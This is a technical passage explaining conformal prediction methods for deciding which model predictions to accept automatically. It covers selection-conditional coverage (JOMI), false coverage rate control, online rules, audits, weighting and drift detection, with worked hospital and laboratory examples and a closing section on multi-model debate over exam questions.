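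The threshold can also differ from case to case. A clinic might want to find patients whose cholesterol will be higher in a month than today, using each patient's current level as the threshold. The method still works if the clinic has no first measurement for the calibration patients, because their scores use only the later outcome. However, the threshold must not be tuned on the calibration data.

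The procedure needs a batch of cases. With only one new compound, m and k are both 1, so the procedure selects the compound if its p-value is at most q, which is the original bound rule with α = q. On the HIV data at q = 0.10, about 80% of the compounds selected this way would be inactive. The FDR would still be at most 10%, because most of the time the method would select nothing, which counts as zero error. A doctor who sees one patient at a time therefore gains nothing from the procedure. Even with large batches, the FDR is an average, so the share of false selections in any one batch can be higher.

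The new cases must also resemble the calibration cases. Random sampling from a fixed library of compounds meets this requirement, but chemists often first test the compounds that look promising. If those compounds are used for calibration, they may differ from the rest of the library.

### Accepting numbers that are close enough

The same approach can limit the expected share of false predictions among those accepted, which a width limit does not do. A user could define a prediction as false when it is wrong by more than a tolerance, say 12 months for the age of a skeleton. Interval width could still rank the cases, and the labelled data would determine how many to accept.

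*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) applies this idea to data labelling, where software labels the cases it can and people label the rest. Its numeric version takes two inputs, an error tolerance and any score for the model's uncertainty. The paper tests it with a permitted error rate of 10% on sentiment scores from GPT-4o and on protein structures predicted by AlphaFold.

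A tolerance still treats errors of 13 and 40 months as equally bad. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) replaces the count of errors with a loss, which can be larger for worse mistakes, and limits the expected average loss among the cases a system trusts. For the skeletal ages, the loss could grow with the error in months.

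## Intensive-care stays: recalibrating the cases a rule accepts

A hospital can plan its beds better if it knows which intensive-care patients will leave soon. Jin and Ren used this problem to study whether conformal intervals still contain the true value at the stated rate for the patients a rule accepts, and how to correct the intervals if they don't. They predicted the number of days each patient spent in intensive care, using data from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital.

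They trained random forests to predict each patient's stay and the typical error of that prediction. In each of 500 runs, they randomly divided other patients into 3,000 for calibration and 2,000 for testing. They built ordinary intervals with the normalised score, although conformalized quantile regression would also work. They then tried two acceptance rules:

- **Width:** accept a patient if the ends of the interval are at most 5 days apart.
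- **Upper bound:** accept a patient if the interval's upper end is below 6 days.

### How the ordinary intervals did

Jin and Ren varied α from 0.1 to 0.9. Under the width rule, the ordinary intervals could miss the true stay for more than a share α of the accepted patients. Under the upper-bound rule, this happened when α was small, the range a hospital would use. Jin and Ren plot the miss rates as curves but don't give the numbers.

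Both rules accept fewer patients when α is small, and the accepted patients can differ more from the rest. At α = 0.9, the intervals are so narrow that the rules may accept most patients, in which case the accepted group resembles the whole population.

As with other numeric predictions, the width rule tends to accept patients whose stays are harder to predict than the model estimates, and their intervals are too narrow.

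The upper-bound rule tends to pick patients whose stays the forest has underestimated. As with the blood-pressure drug, some misses are harmless, because Jin and Ren also count as misses the patients who leave earlier than the interval's lower end.

### Why accepted patients need their own calibration

Suppose we write the details of nine calibration patients and one new patient on separate cards and shuffle them. If the patients are exchangeable, each of the ten cards is equally likely to be the new patient's.

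If the rule accepts the new patient, that eliminates every card whose patient the rule would have rejected. If the remaining cards have higher scores than the eliminated ones, the new patient's score probably ranks high too, and a cutoff based on all the calibration patients will be too low.

Each remaining card is still equally likely to be the new patient's, so the rank argument works if the calibration uses only those cards, but it is difficult to work out which cards remain.

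### Calibrating within fixed groups

This is easy when a patient's group depends only on that patient. Mondrian conformal prediction divides cases into fixed groups and computes a separate cutoff for each. The prostate system did this by calibrating cancers and benign biopsies separately.

The groups can depend on a case's features, its true label or both. If they depend on the label, the method compares each candidate label with the calibration cases in the group the new case would join if that label were correct. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for exchangeable cases, the sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α within every group.

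Accepted patients can be one of these groups. Suppose a hospital decides in advance to accept patients whose estimated typical error is at most 1.25 days. If it calibrates only on those of its 3,000 patients who meet the same limit, the guarantee holds for accepted patients.

The 5-day rule is more complicated because an interval's width depends on the conformal cutoff, which depends on the calibration patients' actual stays. Each calibration patient helped set the cutoff, but the new patient didn't. Under other rules, whether a patient qualifies depends on the other new patients. For example, a hospital with room for 200 patients in a step-down ward might accept the 200 with the narrowest intervals out of 2,000.

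For the 5-day rule, a hospital could split its calibration data again. It could use 1,500 patients to set the cutoff that determines the interval widths, which would settle the rule in advance, and then recalibrate on those of the other 1,500 who pass it. Jin and Ren mention this kind of split as a way to simplify the calculation. But it leaves fewer patients for each step, and it doesn't settle in advance a rule that compares new patients with one another.

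### Swapping patients to find comparable ones

Jin and Ren's method, Joint Mondrian Conformal Inference (JOMI), handles all of these rules. For each accepted patient, it works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate value for the patient's unknown stay.
2. Swap the patient with one calibration patient. The calibration patient now counts as new, with an unknown stay, and the accepted patient joins the calibration set with the candidate stay.
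3. Rerun the acceptance rule. If it accepts the calibration patient in the new role, that patient is comparable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every calibration patient, and compute the usual conformal cutoff from the scores of the comparable ones.
5. Keep the candidate stay if its score is no higher than this cutoff.
6. Repeat for every other candidate stay. The ones kept form the corrected prediction set.

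When the rule accepts the 200 narrowest intervals, each swap replaces one of the 200 accepted patients with the calibration patient. The calibration patient therefore qualifies if their interval is narrower than the 201st narrowest.

The table shows an invented example of the width rule with nine calibration patients and α = 0.2. Each score is the actual error divided by the estimated typical error.

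| Patient | Estimated typical error (days) | Actual error (days) | Score | Interval width (days) | At most 5 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| B | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Yes |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | Yes |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | Yes |
| E | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.8 | Yes |
| F | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 6.0 | No |
| G | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 8.0 | No |
| H | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 | No |
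| I | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 12.0 | No |

The ordinary cutoff is the 8th smallest score (0.8 × 10 = 8), which is 2.0. A new patient has a predicted stay of 4 days and an estimated typical error of 1 day, so the ordinary interval is 2–6 days. It is 4 days wide, and the rule accepts the patient.

JOMI now makes the swaps. For every candidate stay, patients A to D pass the rule and F to I fail. Whether E passes depends on the candidate stay. A stay far from the new patient's prediction adds a high score to the calibration set, which can raise the cutoff from 2.0 to 3.0 and widen E's interval from 4.8 to 7.2 days. E is therefore comparable only for candidate stays within about 2.1 days of the prediction.

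With five comparable patients, the corrected cutoff is their fifth smallest score, because 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 rounds up to 5. With four, it is the fourth smallest. In both cases, this is the highest score, 3.0, so the corrected interval is 4 ± 3, or 1–7 days.

With 3,000 calibration patients, swapping one barely changes the cutoff, so the comparable patients are almost exactly the calibration patients whose own intervals pass the rule.

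A computer can't test every possible length of stay, so Jin and Ren use a shortcut. In the example, it would check the rule at the cutoff of 2.0 and at the calibration scores on either side, 1.8 and 3.0. It then includes, without testing, every candidate stay whose score falls between 1.8 and 3.0. This can make the corrected set slightly too large, but neighbouring scores are usually very close together in a large calibration set.

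### What the theorem guarantees

Jin and Ren prove that the corrected set has selection-conditional coverage:

P(the set contains the truth | the rule accepts the case) ≥ 1 − α

The theorem has two conditions:

- Changing the order of the calibration cases doesn't change which cases the rule accepts.
- The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, even after taking the features of the other new cases into account.

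Independent draws from one population meet the second condition. The first allows very complicated rules, including optimisation software whose workings the user can't inspect.

If no scores tie, there is also an upper limit:

P(the set contains the truth | the rule accepts the case) ≤ 1 − α + E[1/(1 + R)]

Here R is the number of comparable calibration cases and E is the average over repeated draws of the data. Coverage exceeds its target by at most 1 percentage point with 99 comparable cases, but could exceed it by up to 20 points with four. A version that adds a random element to the sets has coverage of exactly 1 − α.

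Unlike the guarantee from conformalized selection, this one also helps a doctor who sees one patient at a time, because it applies only when the rule accepts someone.

Coverage is still averaged over all accepted patients, so it could be lower for those over 80. The hospital could treat "accepted and over 80" as the selected group, but that would leave fewer comparable calibration patients.

Jin and Ren also allow conditions on the whole batch, such as the number of patients accepted. A hospital might want 90% coverage on days when its rule accepts exactly 20 patients. A calibration patient is then comparable only if the rule still accepts exactly 20 after the swap. If the number accepted varies a lot, few calibration patients may be comparable, which can make the intervals wide or unstable.

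### Results for the corrected intervals

JOMI's intervals met the target coverage among accepted patients under both rules. Under the width rule, JOMI met the target by widening the intervals. Almost every prediction set under that rule was a single interval.

Under the upper-bound rule, some sets split into separate pieces at large α. The shortcut can cause this because it always includes lengths of stay whose scores are close to the ordinary cutoff. If the corrected cutoff is much lower, those lengths are separated from the rest of the set. For example, a set might include 2–4 days and about 5 days, but not 4.5 days. This should matter little at the small α that hospitals would use.

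In a third test, software chose patients by their predicted stays, subject to a total budget. The database has no suitable cost data, so Jin and Ren simulated the costs. The software solved the optimisation problem only approximately, which doesn't affect the guarantee. Ordinary intervals again missed the true stay too often, and JOMI met its target.

They also tried a correction that Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published in 2005. It multiplies α by the share of cases accepted, so if a rule accepts a quarter of patients and α = 0.10, each accepted patient gets a 97.5% interval. This guards against the worst case, in which every miss falls on an accepted patient. The correction does not account for which patients the rule accepted, and its intervals were wider than necessary.

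Jin and Ren split one pool of patients at random, which made the patients in these tests exchangeable. The tests therefore don't show how well intervals calibrated on last year's patients would work for this year's.

### When the corrected interval fails the rule

In the invented example, the rule accepted the new patient because the ordinary interval was 4 days wide, within the 5-day limit. The corrected interval reflects the uncertainty more accurately, but it is 6 days wide, so the patient would have failed the limit.

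Jin and Ren consider this desirable. They treat the acceptance rule as given and intend the corrected interval to inform the next decision. This makes sense if a hospital has already chosen patients for a step-down ward and wants to know how long they will need beds. The corrected interval is less useful if the hospital accepted the patients only because their stays seemed predictable to within 5 days.

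The hospital could apply the 5-day limit again to the corrected intervals, but that would select patients a second time. Suppose the rule accepts 400 patients and the corrected intervals miss 40 of their stays, as α = 0.10 allows. If 200 patients pass the second check, all 40 misses could be among them, which would make the miss rate 20%. The hospital could treat the two checks as a single rule and run JOMI on it. This would restore 90% coverage, but the new intervals might again be wider than 5 days.

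One-label sets in two-class tasks have the same problem. On the German credit data at α = 0.05, about 270 of every 1,000 cases had one-label sets, and about 50 of those labels were wrong. To reach 95% coverage among the 270, a correction has to reduce the misses to about 13, which it can do only by adding the second label to some of the sets. At least 37 sets would need it, and probably many more, because the method can't identify which labels are wrong. A set with both labels gives the lender no usable answer, so the lender would have to send those applications for review even though the rule had accepted them.

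For routing, JOMI may be most useful as a check on the rule. If most corrected intervals are close to 5 days wide, the accepted predictions were about as precise as the original limit implied. If they are closer to 8 days, the hospital was accepting cases because their intervals were too narrow, and it should change the rule.

Other methods, covered in the next section, choose the cases and their sets together so that accepted sets remain small enough to use. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) develops one such method, and *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) has the same aim.

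### How many comparable cases the correction needs

With α = 0.10, the corrected interval has a finite width only if there are at least nine comparable calibration cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that each Mondrian group needs about 1/α cases.

A large calibration set can still be too small for a strict rule. If a rule accepts 0.2% of patients, only about six of 3,000 calibration patients will be comparable. At α = 0.01 the correction needs 99 comparable patients, so the rule must accept at least 3.3% of patients, and somewhat more to allow for chance.

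The intervals can still be unstable when the number of comparable patients only meets the minimum. With nine such patients at α = 0.10, the corrected cutoff is the highest of the nine scores, so one unexpectedly long stay can widen the interval for every patient the rule accepts.

Coverage also varies more between calibration sets, because only the comparable patients provide scores for the correction, while the others only help set the acceptance rule. The bound on the miss rate of ordinary intervals is α divided by the automation rate, so these intervals can miss most often under strict rules, which accept few cases. Strict rules also leave the fewest calibration cases for the correction.

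### When the correction makes sets smaller

If ordinary intervals cover accepted patients too rarely, they must cover escalated patients more often than necessary. For example, if overall coverage is 90% and coverage is 80% among the 40% of patients the rule accepts, coverage among the escalated patients is about 97%. The hospital could also run JOMI with escalation as the selection, giving reviewers narrower intervals that still contain the true stay 90% of the time.

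Jin and Ren found errors in both directions when they returned to the HIV screening data and selected the compounds with the highest or lowest predicted activity. With the score that adds up probabilities from the most likely label downwards, ordinary sets contained the true label too rarely for the compounds with the lowest predictions and too often for those with the highest. The pattern reversed with a simpler score, one minus the probability of the label. A user therefore can't tell from the acceptance rule alone whether ordinary sets will be too small or too large.

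At α = 0.8, the ordinary sets for the compounds with the lowest predictions were empty, so none contained the true value. The sets for other compounds contained it often enough to keep average coverage on target. But nobody would screen drugs at such a high α.

### Rules that depend on the order of cases

JOMI does not cover rules that depend on the order of earlier cases. For example, a ward might tighten its width limit after two misses in a row. Its calibration patients are the earlier patients whose lengths of stay are now known. Because reordering them could change the current limit, the rule breaks the theorem's first condition.

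*Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) extends the method to such rules. The new method randomly reorders the entire sequence of patients, including the new one, many times instead of swapping two patients. It keeps the orders in which the rule would accept whoever comes last, and compares the new patient's score with the scores of the last patients in those orders. The coverage guarantee holds for any number of random orders, as long as the user fixes that number in advance.

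Earlier methods for sequences relied on swaps and allowed only a narrow range of rules, such as those that depend on past acceptances and the new patient's features. One of them, EXPRESS, could return intervals of infinite length. Zheng and Jin found that their method did this less often and met its coverage target on drug-discovery data under a range of rules.

Their guarantee still assumes that patients are exchangeable over time. If they are, two recent misses are due to chance. Ward staff who tighten their limit after two misses probably suspect that the patients or treatments have changed, and if they are right, the guarantee no longer applies.

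## Limiting wrong sets across a batch or a stream of cases

JOMI gives each accepted patient an interval with 90% coverage. A laboratory that accepts hundreds of cases a day may care more about what share of the intervals will be wrong. Statisticians have developed a separate guarantee for that share.

### The false coverage rate

Suppose a laboratory accepts 40 cases from a batch of 100 and escalates the other 60, and 3 of the 40 accepted prediction sets miss the true answer. The false coverage proportion is then 3/40, or 7.5%. Misses among the escalated cases don't count. The false coverage rate (FCR) is the average of this proportion over repeated batches, and a batch with no accepted cases counts as zero. An FCR limit of 10% allows 6 misses among 40 in some batches, as long as the average stays at or below 10%.

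The FCR is of little use for a single case. The proportion of accepted sets that miss the truth is then 1 if the system accepts the case and its set misses, and 0 otherwise, so the FCR is the probability that both happen. For any set with marginal coverage, this probability is at most α. For example, a rule that accepts a tenth of cases has an FCR of only 10% even if every set it accepts misses the truth.

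In *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, Solomon and colleagues prove that if the cases are independent and the rule is fixed, the FCR equals the miss rate among accepted cases times the probability that a batch contains at least one accepted case. If a rule accepts 5% of cases, a batch of 10 has about a 40% chance of containing an accepted case, so an FCR of 10% corresponds to a miss rate of about 25%. In a batch of 100, the chance is over 99%, and the two rates are nearly equal.

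Selection-conditional coverage doesn't always limit the FCR either. A rule might accept 99 cases a day on half of all days, with 9% of them wrong, and one case a day on the rest, with a 20% chance of error. Nearly all accepted cases come from the busy days, so the miss rate among accepted cases is 9.1%. But the FCR weights every day equally, so it is 14.5%. This can't happen if coverage holds separately for each number of accepted cases, which JOMI can impose.

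### Applying one rule to calibration and new cases

In *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024) predicted house prices with a coverage target of 90%. Among the houses their rule selected, ordinary intervals contained the true price only 61.5% of the time. The bound for accepted cases allows a miss rate that high only if the rule selected about a quarter of the houses or fewer.

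Their correction takes four steps:

1. Compute a selection score for every calibration case and every new case from its features alone. The estimated typical error would be one choice.
2. Apply the same limit on this score to both groups.
3. Compute the conformal cutoff from the calibration cases that pass.
4. Use that cutoff for the new cases that pass.

Coverage among the selected houses rose to 91.4%. Bao and colleagues prove that the method controls both the FCR and the miss rate of each selected case if the limit treats calibration and new cases alike. A limit fixed in advance meets this condition, as does one that selects the lowest quarter of the calibration and new scores combined. A hospital that picks the 200 best of today's patients sets its limit from the new cases only. In that situation, the method applies a slightly looser limit to the calibration cases.

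This is simpler than JOMI's swaps, but the corrected interval can again be too wide to act on.

### Accepting only sets that remain useful

Gazin and colleagues avoid this by choosing the cases and their sets together. The user first defines which sets are informative enough to act on, such as sets with one label, intervals at most 5 days wide or sets that exclude "normal". If a set is informative, every smaller set inside it must be too. Their first method, InfoSP, then works as follows:

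1. For each new case, find the smallest α at which its prediction set is informative.
2. Sort these values and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to them, as conformalized selection does with its p-values. This selects k of the m cases.
3. Build the sets of the selected cases at the stricter level αk/m.

In the invented intensive-care example, the new patient has an estimated typical error of 1 day, so the interval is at most 5 days wide if the cutoff is at most 2.5. One of the nine calibration scores is above 2.5, so the patient's value is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2.

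Repeatedly shrinking the list of accepted cases gives the same answer. The table shows an invented batch of 1,000 cases with an FCR limit of 10%, where only one-label sets are informative.

| Round | Level used for the sets | One-label sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 600 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 520 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 500 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 500 |

After each round, the level becomes 0.10 times the share of cases still accepted. The search stops when no more cases drop out, and all 500 accepted cases have one-label sets at the final level. The lender who repeatedly lowered α to automate 60% of decisions was doing much the same by hand. Gazin and colleagues prove that the resulting FCR is at most the chosen limit, even though all the cases share one calibration set.

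With two labels and the probability score, every miss at the stricter level falls on an accepted case, so InfoSP uses almost the whole error allowance. But if a user wants sets that exclude "normal", many misses may fall on cases that InfoSP doesn't accept. It still allows for these misses, which makes it too cautious.

When few cases are acceptable, the stricter level can also become extreme. If InfoSP accepts 50 of 1,000 cases with a limit of 10%, it builds their sets at α = 0.005, which takes at least 199 calibration cases. Their second method, InfoSCOP, removes unpromising cases first:

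1. Split the calibration cases into two parts.
2. Use the first part to screen the second part and the new cases together, ignoring the labels of the second part.
3. Run InfoSP on the new cases that pass, using only the calibration cases that pass.

If 100 of the 1,000 new cases pass the screening and the method accepts 50 of them, it builds their sets at α = 0.05 instead of 0.005. Screening can also remove calibration cases with high scores, which makes the remaining sets smaller. However, half the labelled data, or whatever part the user chooses, no longer helps to set the cutoff.

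Gazin and colleagues tested both methods on small photographs of birds, cats and dogs. They used 5,000 photographs for calibration and 1,000 for testing, set a 10% limit on the FCR, and repeated the test 100 times. One rule accepted any set that didn't contain all three animals, and the other accepted sets that excluded "bird". With ordinary conformal sets, the FCR was roughly 15%. Under the first rule, rejected sets contain all three animals and so can't miss, which means that ordinary prediction accepted about two-thirds of the photographs.

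Both new methods kept the FCR within 10%. They accepted fewer photographs than ordinary prediction, but their accepted sets were about the same size on average. InfoSCOP gained nothing under the first rule, but under the second its FCR came close to the 10% limit and it gave more useful results than InfoSP, whose FCR stayed well below the limit.

InfoSP can also calibrate each label separately, as the prostate system did. The FCR limit then holds even if the mix of labels changes between calibration and use, provided that the distribution of cases within each label stays the same. However, when the test photographs contained more birds than the calibration set, calibrating by label produced few useful sets under the rule that excluded "bird".

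Both methods fill empty sets with the most likely label and accept those cases. This can only lower the FCR, but a laboratory that uses empty sets to find unusual specimens would need another way to find them.

### Choosing the best set for each case

InfoSP starts from ordinary conformal sets and makes them stricter. OGInfoSP, a method from Solomon and colleagues, instead looks for the most useful set for each case while deciding whether to accept that case.

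The method gives each possible set a value that depends on its usefulness and on a penalty for possible misses. If the usefulness of a correct set is 1 divided by its number of labels, the value of a set C is

P(C)/|C| + μ × (P(C) − (1 − α))

where P(C) is the model's probability that C contains the truth, |C| is the number of labels, and μ is the weight on reliability. The method picks the set with the highest value and accepts the case if that value is positive.

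In an example from the paper, a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, α is 0.10, and only sets of one or two labels are informative. Reporting the most likely label has a value of 0.5 − 0.4μ, and reporting the two most likely has a value of 0.4 − 0.1μ. The method therefore reports one label if μ is below 1/3, reports two if μ is between 1/3 and 4, and sends the case for review if μ is above 4.

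The method starts with μ at zero and raises it until the estimated error rate among accepted cases is at most α. To compute this estimate, it counts the accepted calibration cases whose sets omit the true label, adds one, scales the total to the size of the new batch, and divides by the number of new cases accepted. The FCR limit holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as cases are independent and the chosen set never loses labels as μ rises.

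In a simulation with ten classes, OGInfoSP gave more cases a set containing the truth than InfoSP or InfoSCOP did, however well separated the classes were. Solomon and colleagues also report, in graphs, a large gain on photographs of ten kinds of object and animal. Their measure gives a correct two-label set half the credit of a correct single label, so it depends on both the number of useful cases and the size of their sets.

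The gain depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are. When the task was to name one animal, OGInfoSP produced almost nothing useful until the team used half the calibration data to correct the network's probabilities. For one-label predictions in two-class problems, OGInfoSP and InfoSP give the same answers, so a lender or a tuberculosis clinic would gain nothing by switching.

### Cases that arrive one at a time

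A batch method can't decide which cases to accept until the whole batch has arrived. A second version of OGInfoSP chooses μ from the calibration cases alone and applies it to each new case as it arrives. In the simulations, its error rates and usefulness were very close to those of the batch version. But its only exact guarantee is that the probability of a new case being both accepted and wrong is at most α, which ordinary conformal prediction already provides. The stronger limit holds approximately when the training and calibration sets are large.

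In 2019, Asaf Weinstein and Aaditya Ramdas proposed a method for streams, originally for confidence intervals. It gives each case its own miscoverage level, even if the system does not accept the case, and keeps the sum of these levels below α times the number accepted so far. This makes the intervals wide, as in Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction. Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, found that the method works for conformal prediction in one restricted setting but does not easily extend beyond it.

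*CAP* (2024) instead builds each interval from comparable past cases. It starts with a labelled set to build intervals for the first arrivals, and adds later cases as their true values become known. The acceptance rule may change over time. CAP compares a new case with an earlier one if the current rule would accept both and the rule in force when the earlier case arrived would have accepted both or rejected both.

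Sale and Ramdas showed that this does not guarantee selection-conditional coverage or control of the FCR, although the method's developers had claimed it did. The table shows why, using the example of a ward that accepts patients whose estimated typical error is below a limit. The limit starts at 1.0 day and rises to 1.5 days once the ward has rejected a patient.

| Patient | Estimated typical error (days) | Limit on arrival (days) | Accepted? |
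|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1.0 | No |
| B | 0.8 | 1.5 | Yes |
| New | 1.2 | 1.5 | Yes |

A's limit would have rejected both A and the new patient, and B's limit would have accepted both B and the new patient. CAP therefore compares the new patient with A and B. But if B had been the latest arrival, CAP would not have compared B with A, because A's limit would have accepted B and rejected A. The comparison group depends on who came last, but the rank argument holds only if the group is the same whichever member is new.

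Their replacement, EXPRESS, keeps an earlier case only if every past rule would have treated it and the new case alike. In the table, it keeps A and drops B. This restores the guarantee but can leave very few earlier cases. In a simulation with 10 initial cases, 20 later ones and α = 0.4, EXPRESS had exactly the right coverage, but 17.7% of its intervals were infinitely long. Intervals built with CAP's method of choosing cases missed the true value too often.

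The simulation used an unusual rule that accepted the last case only if the system had already accepted more than 16 others. It disproves the original claim, but a hospital can't use it to tell how large CAP's error would be on its own patients. Calibrating only on the initial cases that the current rule would accept is simpler and also passed the test. This works if those cases play no part in choosing the rule, though a strict rule may leave few cases for calibration.

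In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced a different approach, which adjusts the sets after every outcome and doesn't assume exchangeability. A simple version for α = 0.10 raises the cutoff by 0.009 after each miss and lowers it by 0.001 after each hit. The cutoff stops drifting only when one set in ten misses. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) updates the cutoff using only the selected cases, and the proportion of misses among them stayed close to its target in tests on images and electricity prices. These updates control only the long-run proportion of misses, so a ward could still have a run of misses before the cutoff rises enough.

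### When only escalated cases have labels

CAP, EXPRESS and the methods that adjust the cutoff after every outcome need the true outcomes of accepted cases, and so does any method that a laboratory recalibrates on recent cases. For intensive-care stays, these outcomes become known anyway because every patient eventually leaves. But if a laboratory accepts a biopsy as benign without review, nobody may ever find out that it was cancer. Pathologists then diagnose only the escalated biopsies, so new calibration data based on their diagnoses contain no accepted cases.

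In a two-class problem, recalibrating only on escalated cases makes the system steadily less cautious. Suppose α = 0.10, a label's score is one minus its probability, and the cutoff is 0.70, so a label enters the set if its probability is at least 0.30. The system escalates a case when both labels enter the set. The true label of every escalated case therefore scores at most 0.70, and a new cutoff at about the 90th percentile of those scores must be lower.

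If the probabilities of the escalated cases are accurate and evenly spread, the new cutoff is about 0.64. The system then accepts some of the cases it used to escalate, and the next recalibration lowers the cutoff to about 0.60. The automation rate and the number of unreviewed errors rise each time, while the sets appear larger than necessary in the reviewers' data.

### Random audits and weighting

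The remedy is to send reviewers a random sample of the accepted cases. Suppose the same system accepts 8,000 of 10,000 cases in a month and escalates 2,000. The laboratory audits each accepted case with 5% probability, which gives about 400 audits, and finds 60 errors. The estimated error rate among accepted cases is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 19%. The singleton formula gave 0.10/0.80 = 12.5%, which is still plausible because it falls just inside this interval.

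An audit gives this estimate without assuming that new cases resemble the old calibration set, but it needs large samples when errors are rare. If 400 audited cases contain no errors, the true rate could still be about 0.7%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1%, the prostate system's α, takes about 3,000 audited cases without an error.

The laboratory can also use the audited cases for calibration, but it can't simply add them to the escalated ones. Of the 2,400 labelled cases, only 60 have sets that miss the truth, which suggests a miss rate of 2.5%. To correct this, each case counts in proportion to one divided by its probability of review:

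| Cases | Number labelled | Probability of review | Weight | Weighted total | Misses | Weighted misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 2,000 | 100% | 1 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted and audited | 400 | 5% | 20 | 8,000 | 60 | 1,200 |
| All | 2,400 | | | 10,000 | 60 | 1,200 |

The weighted miss rate is 1,200/10,000, or 12%, so coverage is 88% instead of the apparent 97.5%.

The laboratory uses the same weights to calculate the new cutoff. It sorts the 2,400 scores and adds up their weights from the lowest score until the sum reaches 90% of the total weight, which includes the weight of the new case in place of the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula. For a new case of the kind the system accepts, the total is 10,020, and 90% of it is 9,018. The scores up to 0.70 have a combined weight of 8,800, so the cutoff has to rise until it includes 11 of the 60 misses, whereas it would have fallen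 without weights.

Ryan Tibshirani, Rina Barber and others proved in 2019 that this kind of weighting preserves marginal coverage if the weights are correct. The probability of review therefore has to be known and can't depend on the unknown answer. Nobody knows those probabilities when staff pick accepted cases to audit because something looks odd. Weighting also can't correct for accepted cases that had no chance of being audited.

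Large weights also make the result noisier. The 2,400 labelled cases carry about as much information as 617 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. A laboratory could audit more often where errors would be most harmful and give those cases smaller weights.

If the laboratory cares only about accepted cases, it can skip the weighting and calibrate on the 400 audited cases, which are a random sample of the accepted ones. Bao and colleagues use the same logic. Some corrected sets may again contain both labels.

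In 2024, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied streams in which the system receives the true label only if the prediction set contains it. In their example, a person searching for a document can identify it only if it is among the results. They proved that their method's average excess loss over the best fixed cutoff shrinks towards zero over time. Routing provides less feedback, because a system that accepts a one-label set without review receives no information about whether the label was right.

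### Detecting a change over time

Weights correct for which cases were reviewed, but not for a change in the cases themselves. A laboratory therefore has to keep checking for such a change, and repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If nothing changes and the tests are independent, a laboratory that tests every week at the 5% level has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

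In the early 2000s, Vovk and others developed tests that allow continuous checking of whether cases are exchangeable. The laboratory starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the ranks of new scores will not be evenly spread. If the cases are exchangeable, no betting strategy has more than a 1% chance of ever turning one unit into 100. The laboratory can look at the total after every case and raise an alarm when it reaches 100.

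Scores that use only the images need no labels, but they can't reveal a change in how the images relate to the diagnosis. They can also raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a slightly different background colour. In 2021, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas proposed tracking the error rate itself and raising an alarm only when it has risen by more than a tolerated amount. This needs labels, which for accepted cases have to come from audits.

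Suppose a new scanner makes the model confidently wrong more often, and the error rate among accepted cases rises from 12.5% to 25%. Reviewers of escalated cases may notice only that they have less work. If the laboratory audits about 93 accepted cases a week, it would expect to find 23 errors instead of 12, so it could probably detect the change within a week or two. A rise from 12.5% to 15% would add only about two errors a week and could go unnoticed for months.

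## Language-model answers and security alerts: certifying the automated share

Researchers who test language models on exam questions can use the answer key to count the errors among accepted answers, whereas a laboratory needs audits to find out how many of its accepted biopsy predictions are wrong.

### Models that debate before they answer

*From Debate to Decision* uses three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B, to answer multiple-choice questions. In the first round, each model answers on its own and gives a probability for every option. In each of three further rounds, the models receive a summary of one another's reasoning and may revise their probabilities. After every round, the software averages the three models' probabilities and keeps each option whose average reaches a conformal cutoff for that round. The software acts on the first set that contains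 only one option. If no round produces such a set, a person receives the options that remain.

The main test used 8,312 questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. Two further tests used LogiQA (logical reasoning) and GPQA (graduate-level science), which have four options per question. Half of each data set was used for calibration, and α was 0.05. For MMLU-Pro, the paper's headline accuracies exclude answers that the system first accepted in the last round, but its automation rates include them. The accuracies in the table include these answers and are calculated from the results for each round.

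| Questions | Tested | Automation rate | Errors among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 676 | 98% | 5.4% |
| Physics | 650 | 87% | 4.2% |
| Chemistry | 566 | 79% | 3.4% |
| Economics | 422 | 74% | 7.1% |
| Psychology | 399 | 54% | 5.1% |
| Engineering | 485 | 53% | 5.5% |
| Health | 409 | 34% | 8.6% |
| Law | 551 | 6% | 11.8% |
| LogiQA | 4,339 | 26% | 10.8% |
| GPQA | 273 | 35% | 8.3% |

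Across the eight MMLU-Pro subjects combined, the system accepted answers to 63% of questions, and 5.2% of those answers were wrong. In law, it accepted only 34 answers, of which four were wrong. The paper describes its guarantee as "marginal, not conditional on set size". With 6.2% of law questions accepted, 95% marginal coverage would allow up to 81% of the accepted answers to be wrong.

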